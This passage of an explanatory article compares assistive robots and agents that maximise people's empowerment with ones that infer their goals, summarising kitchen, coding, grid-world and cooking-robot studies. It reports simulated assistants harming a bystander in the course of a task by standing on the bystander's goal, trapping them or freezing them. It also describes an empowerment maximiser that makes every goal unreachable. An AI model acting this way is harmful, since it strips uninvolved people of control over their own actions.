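Learned empowerment did best in all three kitchens. Its lead over reward inference is weaker evidence against inferring goals in general, because this version of reward inference was never clearly better than a random helper and was much worse in the Cramped Room. In the ring, the robot waited for the player to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. A robot that knew the aim was to deliver soup might have filled that second pot first.

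Myers and colleagues did not test their robot with real people. Later evidence involving people comes from programming. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice. A language model estimates how likely each piece of human-written code is, and the training example ends before the piece that would take the combined probability below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the next four pieces have probabilities of 95%, 90%, 90% and 30%. The combined probability is 77% after three pieces, but the fourth would reduce it to 23%, so the assistant learns to stop after three.

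In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. The language model is in effect a black-box model of programmers, and the assistant uses the model's predictions to decide when to leave the work to them. The same idea might suit a robot that sets out tools, though a robot arm's bad movement may be harder to undo than a bad suggestion, which a programmer can reject with a keystroke.

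### Does more empowerment mean more of what people want?

Myers and colleagues prove a link between empowerment and reward. If γ is close enough to 1, then

√E ≤ (β/e) · J

where E is the person's effective empowerment, J is the average reward they obtain, on a scale from 0 to 1, and e is about 2.72. As before, β measures how reliably the person picks better actions. If β = 5 and E = 1, J must be at least 0.54. If E is only 0.25, the guaranteed minimum is 0.27.

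The proof assumes that the person is noisily rational, that they can eventually reach any state, and that their possible reward functions are spread evenly over all states. In a kitchen, the last assumption means that people are as likely to want the soup in the sink as in a bowl. The robot doesn't use these assumptions when it runs, but the proof that it helps depends on them. Myers and colleagues note that the argument can be adapted to other sets of goals if the robot's objective includes a correction for the states people want more often, which would require knowing what people tend to want.

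Raising E also guarantees only a higher minimum for J. J may already be well above that minimum, and could fall even as the minimum rises. J is an average over all possible goals, so a robot could raise it by helping with 99 goals while blocking the one the person has.

### Controls that don't matter

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows what can happen when people care about only a few states. In its example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. A robot can enable either the controls that lead to the goals or seven switches that have nothing to do with them. With the switches, each step has eight possible results (one of seven flips, or no change), so there are 8³ = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits. With the useful controls, the person can reach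 one of the four goals at one of the three steps, or none at all, so there are 13 possible sequences, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment in the original sense therefore enables the switches and makes every goal impossible to reach.

Effective empowerment avoids this mistake if the person leaves the switches alone. But when no action leads to a goal, a noisily rational person has no reason to prefer one action to another, so they would act at random and flip enough switches to generate most of the 9 bits.

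Mixing up someone's controls doesn't reduce their empowerment either. If turning left suddenly led to the office and turning right to the kitchen, the person in the hallway would still have 1 bit of empowerment, but they would go to the wrong room out of habit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a similar result for a related measure, how much an outcome reveals about the person's goal. In their example, scrambling the controls cuts the success rate from 90% to zero, but the measure stays at 0.9 bits.

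Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose measuring a person's power by what they could achieve:

power = log₂ Σ_g C_g^ζ

C_g is the probability that the person would reach goal g if they tried, reduced for any delay. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours goals the person can reach reliably, and the suggested value is 2. Because the probabilities allow for human error, this measure can penalise offering too many choices. For a noisily rational person with β = 3, the best menu has about 19 options, and adding more would cause too many mistakes to be worthwhile.

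The robot still doesn't have to guess which goal the person has. But it needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people would pursue each one, which means it needs much of an objective-based model. The contents of the list also matter a great deal, because the seven switches add nothing if the list leaves them out but count if it includes every possible state, as Heitzig and Potham recommend.

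### Who else is in the room?

Helping one person can make things worse for another. A robot that clears a hallway for a nurse may push the boxes in front of a patient's door. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues measured this effect in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), using small grids with a simulated user, a simulated bystander and an assistant that moved boxes. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's effective empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

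The researchers generated 100 random layouts for each of four types of assistant. In each layout, they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to help the user reach their goal. They call the second method "goal inference", but the assistant received the goal directly, so the results don't include harm from wrong guesses about the goal. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost control.

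| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Pursuing the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance, but those in the last two are highly significant. Empowerment therefore did no worse than goal-directed help in this respect, and much better when the assistant had more power. Rates near 50% are hard to interpret because the definition counts any loss of control, however small. An assistant that affected the bystander only by accident might slightly reduce their control about half the time, but the 96% rate is far too high to explain this way.

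The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. The goal-directed assistant often froze the bystander, probably because the bystander's movements got in the user's way. The empowerment calculation already treated the bystander's moves as random, so the empowerment assistant may have had less reason to freeze them.

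Yang and colleagues also tried a remedy in which the assistant maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it in 106 layouts where the original empowerment assistant had disempowered the bystander. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these layouts and had no significant effect in the rest, but the user reached their goal significantly less often. The assistant also has to know what every bystander can do, which becomes unrealistic in a busy corridor.

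A plain sum doesn't protect the person with the fewest options, because four bits for one person and none for another count the same as two bits each. Heitzig and Potham instead combine people's power as

−log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ · power_h)

where a larger ξ gives more protection to the least powerful. With ξ = 1, the equal split scores 1 and the unequal one about −0.1. They derive this formula from principles of fairness but have not tested it with people.

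### When someone wants one thing done

Many people who need help don't want more options. Someone with a broken arm may want a jar opened, and clearing a path to every jar in the kitchen wouldn't help. Pursuing a goal also often means giving up alternatives. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that a couple who have a child will have fewer choices of holiday, and that an assistant should not discourage them from becoming parents. The hovering copilot had the same problem, because a craft that has landed can no longer go anywhere else.

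Defenders of empowerment can reply that an inferred goal soon goes out of date when people change their minds. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a cooking robot that deals with such changes. The robot has a list of 30 recipes and many possible ways of making each. As the person works, it keeps up to three sets of past actions that might still be relevant. If none fits any recipe, the robot concludes that the person has switched recipes.

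The robot then has to decide which earlier actions are still evidence of the person's goal. It discards the most specialised ones first, until the remaining actions and the latest one all fit a single recipe. Suppose someone making a berry smoothie fetches berries and switches on the blender, and the robot brings yogurt and a glass. The person then puts the yogurt in the glass instead of the blender. The robot can discard the blender as evidence but keep the berries, which also fit a parfait. To learn more about the goal, it steers the person towards actions that would reveal it, as the group's spoon-fetching robot did.

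Ghose and colleagues tested the method with simulated cooks on all 870 possible switches from one recipe to another. In one set of tests, the cooks also made a mistake on 10% of their steps. When the cooks changed recipes, the robot identified the new one sooner than it did with a standard method that updates its estimate from recent actions, and the cook and robot needed fewer extra steps. The only test on a physical robot was a demonstration with one of the researchers.

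This answers the objection that goals change, but only for goals already on the robot's list. If someone invented a 31st recipe, the robot would have the same trouble that missing goals caused in the experiment with trapped walkers. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, a 2026 paper on assistive robot arms, treats determining which goals are likely in the current scene as a separate problem, which the robot must solve before it can infer which goal the person has.

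A robot can also combine the two approaches. Du and colleagues point out that their goal-inferring robot would have avoided its failure by switching to empowerment, because it would then have moved the block off the goal. Heitzig and Potham suggest a more gradual combination, in which the robot weights each possible goal by how likely it seems. With equal weights the robot keeps options open, and as evidence builds up it concentrates on one goal.

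Suppose the robot in the hallway has time either to partly clear both doors, which gives the person an 80% chance of getting through whichever one they choose, or to completely clear the kitchen door and leave the office door blocked. With ζ = 2, partly clearing both doors scores 0.8² = 0.64 whichever room the person wants. Clearing only the kitchen door scores the probability that they want the kitchen. The robot therefore partly clears both doors if that probability is 50%, but clears only the kitchen door if it is 90%. In the second case, a person who wants the office has to wait while the robot goes back to clear that door.
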